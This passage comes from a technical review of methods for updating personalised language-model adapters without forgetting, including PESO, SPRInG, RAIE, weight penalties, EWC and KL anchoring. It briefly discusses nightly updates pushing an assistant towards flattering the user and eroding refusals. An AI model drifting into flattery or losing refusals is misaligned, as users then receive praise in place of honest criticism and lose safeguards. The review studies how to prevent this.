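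PESO was also tested separately on new users and on users who had been away and come back, using a ranking score that gives more credit when the right item is nearer the top. It scored 0.0170 for returning users, against 0.0154 without the penalty, and 0.0122 for new users, against 0.0116. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty preserves something useful, though the paper doesn't report how many users had returned.

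PESO does not seem to reduce forgetting when it is measured directly. Its performance on earlier blocks fell by at least as much as the unpenalised adapter's, and on one block it fell by 0.0107, compared with 0.0087. Yoo and colleagues call this forgetting benign because the model is shedding outdated trends. They may be right, but the measure can't distinguish an outdated preference from one that the user still has.

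### Why cumulative adapters did badly

Cumulative adapters are similar to merged adapters. A new adapter is trained for each period, while the old ones stay frozen and active. In Wu's experiment with seven languages, merged adapters retained what they had learned earlier better than a shared adapter did. On the recorded user histories, however, cumulative adapters did worse than the shared adapter, and for films they did much worse than no further training.

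Yoo and colleagues attribute the lower scores of cumulative adapters to returning users. If a frozen adapter favours guitars for a user who now wants drums, the new adapter has to cancel that effect before it can add anything. To test this, they divided the same instrument data so that each user appeared in only one block. Cumulative adapters then scored 8% below the single adapter, compared with 27% below when the data was split by time.

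This supports the explanation, but the two versions differ in other ways. In the original order, at least two thirds of the users in each later instrument block are new. These blocks also contain many new products, which the random division spreads more evenly.

The damage seems to have come more from training each new adapter from scratch on a small block of data than from keeping the old adapters. When each new adapter started from the previous one's weights instead, the version that kept every old adapter went from 27% below the single adapter to 2% above it.

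All these versions are limited because each product's code, four tokens derived from its description, never changes. *Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that PESO and similar methods largely overlook the need to update these codes when people start using existing products differently.

### SPRInG: training on selected texts

PESO trains on everything that arrives. SPRInG, by Kim and Kim, gives each user a separate adapter and trains it on only 30% of each period's texts. It chooses them by comparing how well the base model and the current adapter predict each one:

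$$S=\log p_{\text{base}}-\log p_{\text{adapter}}+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}$$

The probabilities are averaged per token on the log scale, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. The first two terms are high when the adapter predicts a text worse than the base model does, which suggests that the user has changed. The last term is meant to exclude garbled text. Here are three made-up cases:

| Text | Base model | Adapter | Score |
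|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| New style | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Garbled | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.7 |

Texts in the new style score highest, so SPRInG trains on them. But Ines's wedding speech would probably score high too. And because the score only ranks texts within a period, SPRInG trains on the top 30% even when the user hasn't changed.

Kim and Kim tested it on 100 researchers' abstracts and 100 shoppers' reviews from LongLaMP, a benchmark built from real users' writing. They divided each history into five periods and held out the last tenth of each. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user really wrote. These are the results for the adapter alone:

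| Training data | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Everything | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |

For abstracts, half of the improvement over training on everything comes from simply using less data. For reviews, the share is about three quarters, but the whole improvement is only 0.004.

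When Kim and Kim made $\alpha$ infinite, so that the ranking depended only on the base model and not the adapter, ROUGE-1 went from 0.324 to 0.323 for abstracts and didn't change for reviews. They explain that the two parts of the score tend to agree and that the benchmark contains little garbled text. That is plausible, but the part of the score designed to detect changed preferences has still not been shown to help.

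Xie and colleagues found that WASP did slightly better when it updated on every batch than when it updated only after a surprising one. This is consistent with SPRInG's results, because WASP saves the batches it skips and processes them together later, while SPRInG never trains on the 70% it skips.

### The store of difficult examples

After each update, SPRInG uses the new adapter to rescore the selected texts and those already in a store, then keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Kim and Kim call this store a replay buffer, but SPRInG never trains on the stored texts again. Instead, it searches them when the user makes a request.

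The search returns the two closest matches by keyword, and a gate discards any match that scores below a threshold. If any match passes, the model predicts each next token twice, with and without the retrieved text, and averages the two sets of probabilities. About 92% of requests for abstracts had a match that passed the gate, against 41% of requests for reviews. The gate raised ROUGE-1 for reviews from 0.319 to 0.326 and made almost no difference for abstracts. Generation took about 1.6 times as long when the model predicted each token twice.

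Most of SPRInG's advantage comes from this store. The full system scored 0.350 on abstracts, and the best competing method, which replays old examples during training, scored 0.337. Without retrieval, SPRInG's adapter scored 0.324.

Kim and Kim also tested an abrupt change. For 20 users, they replaced two periods in the middle of the history with another user's, then switched back. ROUGE-1 in the final period was 0.346, compared with 0.349 without the interruption. They didn't test any other method this way, so there is no comparison for this apparently excellent recovery. Much of what the adapter learned may also have been how to write abstracts in general, which another user's papers teach just as well.

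### RAIE: a separate adapter for each kind of interest

*RAIE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids overwriting by separating interests. It converts short stretches of people's viewing or visiting history into vectors and groups similar vectors into regions, each with its own LoRA adapter. Three regions worked best for films and five for Yelp.

RAIE compares each new stretch of history with the centre of each region. If one region is clearly closest, RAIE adjusts that region. If two are almost equally close, it widens the boundary of the closer one. If no region reaches a confidence threshold, it sets the example aside and eventually creates a new region. It then trains each region's adapter, and at prediction time it uses the adapter whose region best matches the user's recent history.

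The confidence comes from a softmax over the similarities, which depends only on the differences between them. Similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same confidence as 0.4, 0 and 0. An interest unlike anything seen before can therefore end up in an old region because the other regions are even less similar to it.

Zeng and colleagues trained on the earliest half of each dataset, updated once on the next 30% and tested on the rest. The table shows how often a language model's ten suggestions included the right item.

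| Method | Films, old | Films, later | Yelp, old | Yelp, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 23.9% | 3.6% | 1.23% | 0.51% |
| One adapter | 11.1% | 8.8% | 0.71% | 0.68% |
| One adapter with replay | 26.8% | 8.9% | 1.05% | 0.79% |
| RAIE | 27.7% | 9.4% | 1.25% | 0.85% |

Replay more than doubled the single adapter's score on old film choices but raised its score on later ones by only 0.1 points. The adapter without replay had forgotten a great deal by the usual standard, but the lost information would have done little to help predict what people watched next.

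RAIE does best in every column. But it also mixes original data into its training, so the fair comparison is with replay, which it beats by about half a point on later films. The experiment includes only one update, so it can't show what happens as regions and adapters accumulate.

### A month of cookbooks

Suppose Ines buys and reviews thrillers until the end of February, only cookbooks in March, and thrillers again from April. The provider updates her model at the end of each month. To compare the methods, assume she has her own adapter under each one.

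On a scale where 0 is the best adapter for thrillers and 1 the best for cookbooks, each PESO update covers half the distance to the best adapter for that month's data if $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda$. The cookbook data in March moves the adapter from 0 to 0.5, and the thriller data in April and May brings it back to 0.25 and then 0.125. Without the penalty, an adapter trained for long enough would go to 1 in March and back to 0 in April.

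| Method | Kept at the end of March | Kept at the end of April |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no penalty | Mostly cookbooks | Mostly thrillers |
| Cumulative adapters | Both, in separate frozen adapters | Both, plus another thriller adapter |
| PESO | Half of each | Thrillers, with a quarter of the shift to cookbooks |
| SPRInG | An adapter trained on the reviews it selected, and up to 50 stored reviews | The same, with some thriller reviews added |
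| RAIE | An unchanged thriller adapter and a cookbook adapter | Both |

RAIE handles the return best if it separated cookbooks from her other interests. It would still be slow to adjust at the start of April, because Ines's recent purchases are all cookbooks and would make it select the wrong adapter.

A less obvious weakness of SPRInG is that once its store is full, it discards the examples the adapter currently handles best. If those are thriller reviews, and training in March then weakens what the adapter learned about thrillers, the reviews are no longer in the store. The store also starts empty, so it never contains reviews from before the first update.

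If Ines had stayed with cookbooks, the adapter without a penalty would have been the best single adapter in April, and PESO would have lagged behind. Her history up to the end of March is the same whether or not she stays with them, so no score computed from it can distinguish the two cases. A provider can only guess how often such changes last, keep both adapters, or ask her.

Keeping both versions is practical for books because her recent purchases show which one to use. It is harder for her writing because the same request can call for plain or expansive prose, and a router would have no information for choosing between them. Asking her which she wants seems better there than any of these methods.

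### What these tests leave out

All three methods score well if they predict what a person bought or wrote next. That is a reasonable target for a shop, but Ines doesn't always want an assistant to write as she does. A model that copied her habit of missing the word limit, for example, would score well on ROUGE.

The recommenders are also restricted to valid product codes during these tests, so a model could have lost its ability to speak Spanish, do algebra or refuse harmful requests without its score falling. The evaluations of SPRInG, RAIE and WASP don't cover refusals or general skills such as mathematics either, although Kim and Kim warn that adaptation could make a model drift towards harmful aims.

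Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did check general skills. They trained models on 14,000 real conversations, using each user's next message as a sign of what was wrong with the previous reply. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 62.5 to 63.3 on a broad knowledge test and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions. A smaller model lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts. Training on real chats therefore needn't damage general skills. But they pooled many people's conversations, so their results are weak evidence about one person's adapter after months of updates. None of the benchmarks in their main comparison tests refusals.

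None of these papers reports drift measurements from a deployed service. Two of PESO's researchers work at Amazon, but the study uses public reviews. The closest evidence is Cursor's account of its coding model's falling edit rate, but that concerns one model shared by all users. These sources don't show how far a real customer's adapter moves in a year or what it forgets.

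## Tests of penalties on weight changes

A provider can limit how far Ines's adapter drifts by adding a charge for drift to the training loss. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed this for image networks in 2018 under the name L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(W)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W-W_0\|_F^2$$

The penalty pulls the weights towards their initial values $W_0$, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Distance in weight space is a weak guide to what a model has forgotten, so limiting it may protect some abilities but not others. The penalty's effect on drift itself is easy to derive.

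The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda$ times the current displacement $d=W-W_0$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$d_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,d_t+s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the step that the new data alone would cause. Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 and every step has norm 0.01. If the steps all point the same way, the drift stops growing when the 1% that the penalty removes equals the 0.01 that the data add, which happens at a drift of 1. If they point in random directions, the squared drift $v$ settles where $v=0.99^2v+0.0001$. That gives $v=0.005$, or a drift of about 0.07.

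| Steps | Aligned, no penalty | Aligned, penalty | Random, no penalty | Random, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The penalty is most effective against a small push that stays in one direction, such as the push towards praise in the earlier example. There, 1,000 updates moved the model by 1 towards praise and by 0.32 in unrelated directions. With this penalty, those movements settle at 0.1 and 0.07. But the movement towards praise is still the larger of the two, and the penalty just as strongly resists movement towards the plain prose that Ines asked for.

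In an actual run, steps also shrink once the model fits its data, and Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### The price in learning

The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ also shrinks earlier weight changes, so a penalty that protects the base model can erase what the assistant learned from its user. In the example above, a change that later data don't reinforce loses half its size in 69 steps. At 40 steps a night, the limit in Kongsilp's simulations, only 6% of Tuesday's deadline correction would remain a week later.

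The penalty also stops new training short of its target, by the same formula as for PESO. For example, an update that covers half the distance to the target leaves a quarter of the avoidable loss.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* tested how L2 penalties affect both learning and forgetting. It used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B on school maths and measured forgetting with three commonsense tests. Without a penalty, the model scored 60.9% on commonsense and 24.8% on maths. A weak penalty raised commonsense to 63.3% and left maths at 24.8%. A strong one raised commonsense to 65.7% but lowered maths by about a quarter, to 18.4%.

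In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) used full fine-tuning to train Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 maths examples and got a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

| Method | Commonsense | General knowledge | Code | New maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.5% | 54.3% | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.7% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 67.0% |
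| Full fine-tuning with L2 penalty | 53.6% | 51.3% | 33.6% | 66.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 53.1% | 51.0% | 34.0% | 63.8% |

The penalty restored most of the lost code ability and lowered the maths score by a tenth of a point. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the maths score by half a point. In both models, full fine-tuning with the penalty led to roughly as much forgetting as LoRA and more learning, which is another reason to doubt that LoRA is unusually good at protecting the base model.

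The same penalty reduced forgetting much less in image networks. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on other images cut its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, from 79% to 37%. With the L2 penalty, ImageNet accuracy was still only 45%. The penalty hardly changed accuracy on the new images, so a stronger one might have preserved more of the ImageNet accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues' own method reweights the training examples instead of penalising weight changes. It multiplies each example's loss by $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the base model's loss on that example and $\tau$ is the median loss. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. On Llama, this kept slightly more of the old abilities than the L2 penalty but learned slightly less maths. The method would usefully reduce the influence of Ines's wedding speech, but it would also reduce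 the influence of corrections on which the base model has a high loss, which are often the ones worth learning.

### Weight decay on an adapter

Many LoRA runs already penalize weight changes through weight decay, which multiplies every trainable weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights towards zero, which is far from the base model's weights. In LoRA, it shrinks $A$ and $B$, which pulls the correction $BA$ towards zero and the model towards its base. The product $BA$ shrinks about twice as fast as each factor.

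At ordinary settings, weight decay barely shrinks earlier updates. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step removes about two millionths of the product of the two LoRA matrices. At 40 steps a night, weight decay alone would take about 24 years to halve one night's update.

Stronger decay would also change the shape of the update. The nuclear norm $\|BA\|_*$ is the sum of the product's singular values, and for any pair of factors

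$$\tfrac12\big(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big)\;\ge\;\|A\|_F\|B\|_F\;\ge\;\|BA\|_*$$

The two ends are equal when the factors share each singular value evenly. Since training can choose the split, a squared penalty on the factors is in effect a penalty on the nuclear norm of the product. (With AdamW the match is approximate, because AdamW applies the decay separately from its rescaled gradients.)

Suppose the best fit to the new data is an update with two components, of sizes 1 and 0.05, and the loss is half the squared distance from that target. An L2 penalty on the product of the LoRA factors with $\lambda=0.1$ divides both sizes by 1.1, leaving 0.91 and 0.045. A nuclear norm penalty of the same strength subtracts 0.1 from each, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.9 and 0. Weight decay on the factors acts like a nuclear norm penalty on their product, so strong decay favours updates with few directions.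 This may be undesirable, since the model that Sawada and Goyal trained forgot less when they spread its update across more directions.

### Fixed and moving anchors

Merging an adapter changes which model weight decay pulls towards. Once the provider has merged Monday's adapter and started a fresh one, weight decay on Tuesday's adapter pulls the model back towards Monday's merged model and no longer shrinks Monday's update.

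The same happens with any anchor that the provider resets each period, including PESO's. Suppose the penalty keeps the model within 0.1 of where it started each period. After 50 periods, the model can be 50 × 0.1 = 5 from its base if it moves in the same direction every period, or 0.71 if the movements are orthogonal. A fixed anchor with the same limit would keep it within 0.1 of the base throughout.

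A provider can merge adapters and still use a fixed anchor. If $S$ is the sum of the merged updates, it penalises

$$\|S+BA\|_F^2=\|S\|_F^2+2\langle S,BA\rangle+\|BA\|_F^2$$

which it can compute from the saved adapter files. But the middle term rewards a new adapter for pointing against $S$, in other words for undoing what Ines has already taught. A fixed anchor favours the base model's refusals over Ines's plain prose, and a moving anchor does the reverse.

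Two L2 penalties, one towards $W_0$ and one towards last night's weights, add up to a single L2 penalty towards a weighted average of the two. With equal strengths, they pull the model towards the midpoint, where it may have half the old refusals and half the new style. To preserve one ability while another changes, the penalty has to be stronger on some weights than on others.

### Elastic weight consolidation

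In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives each weight its own penalty:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the weight's value after the old training. $F_i$ is its Fisher weight, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to $w_i$. To estimate it, the provider runs old prompts through the model, computes the gradient for each answer, squares every entry and averages. (A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the answers in the dataset instead of ones sampled from the model.)

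Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher values $F$ approximate the loss's curvature. For example, say one weight has $F=100$, another has $F=0.01$, and the new loss has curvature 1 in both. At $\lambda=1$, the first weight moves about 1% of the way to the value that minimizes the new loss, and the second moves about 99%. With a plain L2 penalty of the same strength, both would move halfway.

EWC keeps only one number per weight, so it doesn't account for how weights interact. In the earlier example with two weights, the curvature was 100 when both rise together and zero when one rises as the other falls. EWC gives each weight a Fisher value of 50. Its penalty for adding 0.1 to both is therefore 0.5, although this change raises the old loss by 1.0. The penalty is also 0.5 for raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1, which doesn't raise the old loss.

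EWC also gives little protection to refusals that a model makes with high probability. For a choice between refusing and complying, the Fisher weight on the gap between their scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. This weight is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. It is low at 0.99 because small changes in the gap then barely affect $p$, but a large enough change would still remove the refusal.

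A stream of user data also has no obvious point at which to compute the Fisher weights and no list of what to protect. A provider could compute one set on fixed prompts for algebra and refusals, using the base model as the anchor, and separate sets on Ines's lessons, using the model's weights just after each lesson as the anchor. These anchors would remain distinct because each would pull hardest on different weights. However, such protection hardly improved recall of facts stated once in the simulated histories of Vijayvargiya and Lokesh.

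### Why the penalty belongs on the product

*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing Fisher weights for the small LoRA factors $A$ and $B$ and penalising each separately, the obvious shortcut, generally gives a different penalty from the one on the full matrix. A small change to the product of the factors is the sum of one part from $A$ and one from $B$. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which separate penalties leave out.

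Penalizing changes to $A$ and $B$ separately can block a harmless change and penalize a harmful one too lightly. Consider a single weight with $A=B=1$, a Fisher weight of 1 and $\lambda=1$. If $B$ rises to 1.1 and $A$ falls to 0.9, their product becomes 0.99. The correct penalty is 0.00005, but the separate penalties add up to 0.01, which is 200 times as much. If both rise to 1.1, the product becomes 1.21 and the correct penalty is 0.022, but the separate penalties still add up to 0.01.

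EWC-LoRA computes the Fisher weights for the full matrix and applies them to the entries of the product of the two LoRA factors, while training only those factors. After each task, it merges the adapter, multiplies the accumulated Fisher weights by 0.9 and adds the new ones.

The clearest test used images rather than text. A classifier learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 in ten batches of ten. In the table, the retention score is the share of its best accuracy on earlier batches that the classifier still had at the end. The learning score compares its accuracy on each new batch with that of a model trained on that batch alone.

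| Penalty | Final accuracy | Retention | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% |
| Fisher weights fixed in advance | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% |
| Separate, on $A$ and $B$ | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% |
| On the product | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% |

Penalising the product scores 1.5 points higher than penalising the factors separately, with standard deviations of 0.6–0.7 over five runs. Nearly all of the gain is in learning, as one would expect if separate penalties also penalise harmless changes. Penalising the product uses more memory because it needs as many Fisher weights as there are weights in the full matrices. They took 6 extra gigabytes in this experiment, compared with 4 for separate penalties.

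For the row with Fisher weights fixed in advance, Zheng and colleagues computed the weights on the same images the model was about to learn, so the penalty probably resisted changes that the new tasks needed. A provider that wants to set up permanent protection for the base model might get a better result than this row shows by computing the weights on algebra or refusal prompts instead.

EWC-LoRA was also tested on four text classification tasks, in three orders, against O-LoRA, a rival method that penalises overlapping directions. With T5-large, an older language model, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% and O-LoRA 75.0%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were 63.1% and 60.0%. These results are mildly encouraging, but the comparison has no LoRA run without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much EWC contributes.

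For nightly updates, the details of the method matter more than these scores. The anchor moves after every merge, and the decay factor of 0.9 compounds, so after 30 nights the Fisher weights from the first night count for about 4% of their original value. That may suit Ines's changing preferences. But unless the provider supplies Fisher weights for the base model, the first night has no penalty, and later nights protect the model weights that mattered for Ines's lessons. If those lessons never include algebra, the penalty protects algebra only if it happens to depend on the same model weights.

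### The Laplace method

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* presents a method called LaLoRA. Before fine-tuning, LaLoRA runs a batch from each of a few general datasets through the base model and computes Fisher weights for the adapter. It then trains the adapter with a penalty for moving away from its initial values, scaled by these Fisher weights. The method is named after the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible settings of the weights as a bell curve that is narrow in directions where the old loss is steep.

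On the same maths and commonsense tests as before, LaLoRA at its strong setting scored 64.9% on commonsense and 24.0% on maths, compared with 65.7% and 18.4% for the strong L2 penalty. The Fisher weights therefore recovered most of the lost maths performance while lowering the commonsense score by less than a point. At the weaker settings, LaLoRA scored 63.5% and 25.3%, and L2 scored 63.3% and 24.8%. These differences are too small to separate the two methods, given three runs each and standard deviations of one to two points in maths. Knowing which weights matter seems to help only when the penalty is strong enough to interfere with learning.

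LaLoRA weights $A$ and $B$ separately, which Zheng and colleagues advise against. I think the two can be reconciled by looking at where each computes its Fisher weights.

LaLoRA computes separate Fisher weights for $A$ and $B$ on a fresh adapter, where $B$ is zero. The gradient for $A$ is then also zero, so the Fisher weights for $A$ are zero, as is the cross term between $A$ and $B$ that separate weights omit. Separate weights are therefore accurate for small changes to a new adapter. On an adapter that has already trained for a month, both factors are nonzero and the cross term matters. Even in a single run, the penalty applies only to changes in $B$, so once $B$ has grown, doubling $A$ doubles the weight change $BA$ without increasing the penalty.

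The method needs very little data. Fisher weights computed from one batch of a single dataset reduced forgetting on all three commonsense tests, and more elaborate estimates of the curvature did no better. A provider could easily add a batch of refusals and a batch of Spanish to the data used to compute the Fisher weights. The experiment didn't test this, and it covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show how well Fisher weights from the first round describe the model after a hundred more.

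### Four penalties under the same settings

*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four penalties in a system that searches 34,396 skills for AI agents. Each skill is a short set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns texts into vectors for searching, on 13,271 mostly synthetic examples. Two of the penalties, L2 and EWC, act on the adapter's weights. The other two penalise changes in the skills' vectors and in how the model ranks the skills.

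The table gives the share of correct skills among the first ten results. The first and last columns show results on real tasks from two different benchmarks.

| Training | 21 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 10 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.850 |
| Aggressive LoRA, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Gentle LoRA, L2 | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Gentle LoRA, EWC | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.850 |
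| Gentle LoRA, vector penalty | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Gentle LoRA, ranking penalty | 0.540 | 0.608 | 0.850 |
| Gentle LoRA, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.609 | 0.850 |

In the last row, the model did just as well without the penalty when it was trained with gentler settings (half the rank, a quarter of the learning rate and adapters on the attention layers only). This result, an average of three runs from the appendix of Murtaza and colleagues' paper, casts doubt on their conclusion that the penalties prevent forgetting. Raising the rank to 32 made the model worse on the real tasks with or without the vector penalty.

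The penalties may have been too weak to have any effect, because the L2 and EWC formulas divide by the number of trainable weights. With a million weights, a strength of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 in each weight, the L2 gradient on any one weight is two billionths. The comparison is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the four methods. Like the comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, it does support trying a lower learning rate before adding a penalty.

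### Penalties on direction

O-LoRA and ELLA allow an update to be large as long as it avoids the directions that earlier ones used. Both train a new adapter for each task. O-LoRA, from 2023, adds a penalty that Das Biswas and colleagues write as

$$\sum_{i<t}\|P_i^\top P_t\|_F^2$$

where $P_i$ is one factor of adapter $i$, arranged with one column per rank. The penalty is zero when the new adapter's columns are orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The updates themselves are then orthogonal too, so their squared norms add. Fifty updates of 0.1 would give a drift of 0.71, with no chance of reaching 5.

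But strict orthogonality also rules out the useful overlap that Das Biswas and colleagues want to keep, and O-LoRA has to store every past adapter. Their own method, ELLA, adds the past updates into one matrix $W_{\text{past}}$, multiplies it entry by entry with the new update and penalises the squared result:

$$\sum_{i,j}(W_{\text{past}})_{ij}^2\,(\Delta W_t)_{ij}^2$$

ELLA's penalty on a new change of 0.1 is 2,500 times larger for an entry that past updates changed by 0.5 than for one they changed by 0.01. The penalty has the same form as EWC-LoRA's, with the squared past change in place of the Fisher weight. ELLA therefore needs no old data, but it assumes that the weights that changed most matter most. It also ignores the sign of a change, so if Ines asks for plain prose again, ELLA penalizes strengthening what the model learned on Monday as much as reversing it.

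Several papers report results for these methods on the same four text classification tasks with T5-large. The table gives the final average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Das Biswas and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Sincari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 47.9 | 76.4 (on the product) | – |
| O-LoRA | 71.6 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| ELLA | 79.9 | – | 79.6 |
| Merged adapters, no penalty | – | – | 75.8 |
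| Merged adapters, no penalty, Muon | – | – | 81.2 |

The last column comes from *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau, 2026). O-LoRA's score varies by more than nine points between papers, which is more than ELLA's original lead over it. In the rerun, over five seeds and three task orders, O-LoRA scored slightly higher than ELLA. The plain baseline reached 75.8, compared with 63.6 in a later version of the ELLA paper, and Sincari and colleagues can't explain the difference.

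Both penalties still beat plain adapters trained with AdamW by about four to five points, but switching the optimiser to Muon did as well without any penalty. Muon cut the average drop in score on earlier tasks from 9.7 points to 2.7, and the model learned each new task as well as it did with AdamW. Muon makes the singular values of each update to a LoRA factor roughly equal. At rank 8, AdamW's steps used the equivalent of 1.4 directions and Muon's used 7, although the steps were about the same size.

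Combining a penalty with Muon was no better. O-LoRA with Muon scored 80.3, and ELLA with Muon fell to 71.2 because the model learned less of each task. On TRACE, a harder sequence of eight tasks that includes code and several languages, both penalties scored below plain LoRA under AdamW, at 24.2 and 25.0 against 25.9. Forgetting on TRACE was under a point for every method, so a penalty had little to prevent. Muon still raised plain LoRA's score to 31.4, but by improving learning rather than reducing forgetting.

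Muon needs neither task boundaries nor saved adapters, which would suit a stream of user data. But there is little evidence for it, and in the full fine-tuning experiment described earlier, the model trained with Muon forgot more than the one trained with Adam.

O-LoRA and ELLA protect only what earlier adapters changed, which is a more basic limitation for Ines. The penalty is zero on the first night because there are no earlier adapters, and on later nights it still doesn't cover the base model's algebra or refusals. Wu's identity for a single layer shows that an update can be orthogonal to every earlier update and still disturb an old ability if it overlaps with the inputs that ability uses.

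### Removing parts of an update

SLoRA, presented at ACL 2026, removes components of an update that it treats as noise. This is appealing because training on a small dataset picks up accidental patterns in it, and a component that doesn't help with the new task can only do harm elsewhere.

It is hard to tell which components those are, and size is a poor guide. Suppose an update has four components, of sizes 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dropping the two smallest reduces the update's L2 drift by less than 1%. If one of those two is aligned with an old input of length 10, dropping it prevents a change of 1 in the layer's output, which could be worthwhile. If the largest component is aligned with that input instead, the output changes by 10, and the filter does not remove that component.

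Two papers on models that handle both images and text give reasons to worry more about the large components. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* attributes forgetting to updates in which a few directions carry most of the learning. Its method, EBLoRA, spreads the update more evenly and avoids directions that mattered for earlier tasks. It preserved earlier knowledge better in the paper's experiments. This agrees with the Muon results and suggests that a filter that keeps only the strongest directions could make the imbalance worse.

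Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KeepLoRA*, examined the model's weights instead of the update. They found that general knowledge lies mainly in the principal subspace (the strongest directions of the weight matrices) and task-specific knowledge in the weaker directions. If so, a provider should judge each component of Ines's update by where it points in the base model's weights. It may be worth removing a small component in a principal direction but keeping a large one in a weak direction, since that may be what she taught the model.

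## Tests of keeping outputs close to a reference model

Ines sees only her assistant's replies, so penalties on its weights protect it indirectly. A provider can penalise changes in its outputs instead, as two of the four penalties that Murtaza and colleagues compared do. The provider keeps a frozen reference model, such as the base model, and trains the assistant to minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}},\,p)$$

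Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the reference and the assistant give, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose "Draft the introduction" has only two possible replies, one plain and one ornate. The base model writes the plain one 20% of the time, and all of Ines's examples are plain. The probability of a plain reply that minimises the total is then

$$p=\frac{1+0.2\beta}{1+\beta}$$

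This is a weighted average of her data (100%) and the reference (20%). The average is 93% at $\beta=0.1$, 60% at $\beta=1$, and 36% at $\beta=4$.

If the provider also computes the penalty on algebra prompts, the loss on those prompts is lowest when the model answers as the reference does, whatever the value of $\beta$, because Ines's data contain no algebra. A penalty on museum prompts always competes with learning plain prose, but a penalty on algebra prompts needn't, as long as the model has enough capacity to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

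### The two directions of KL

The objective above uses forward KL, which puts the reference distribution first, while reverse KL puts the trained model's first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the first distribution supplies the samples, so forward KL averages over what the reference would write and reverse KL over what the trained model writes.

For example, training might reduce the share of replies that point out a flaw in a draft from 10% in the base model to almost none, or raise the share that flatter the user from almost none to 10%.

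| Change | Reference | Trained model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism disappears | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Flattery appears | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |

Forward KL is better at preserving old behaviours, while reverse KL is better at preventing new ones. For small changes, the two divergences are almost equal.

### From Learning without Forgetting to DPO

Li and Hoiem introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2016 as Learning without Forgetting. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new task's images, then trained on the new labels while keeping the outputs for the old categories close to the recorded ones. This needs no old images, but it protects the old categories only to the extent that processing the new images uses what the network learned about them. Applied to Ines's chats, the method would keep the assistant's writing about museums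 close to the base model's but do little to preserve its ability in algebra.

Researchers training language models on human preferences later adopted a similar penalty. They maximised a reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the initial model, mainly to stop the model from exploiting faults in the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues note in *RL's Razor* that practitioners found the penalty also reduced forgetting. As in the earlier flattery example, the best policy multiplies the initial model's probability for each reply by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

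Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, turns this formula around. It treats $\beta\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so it can train directly on pairs of a preferred reply $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$:

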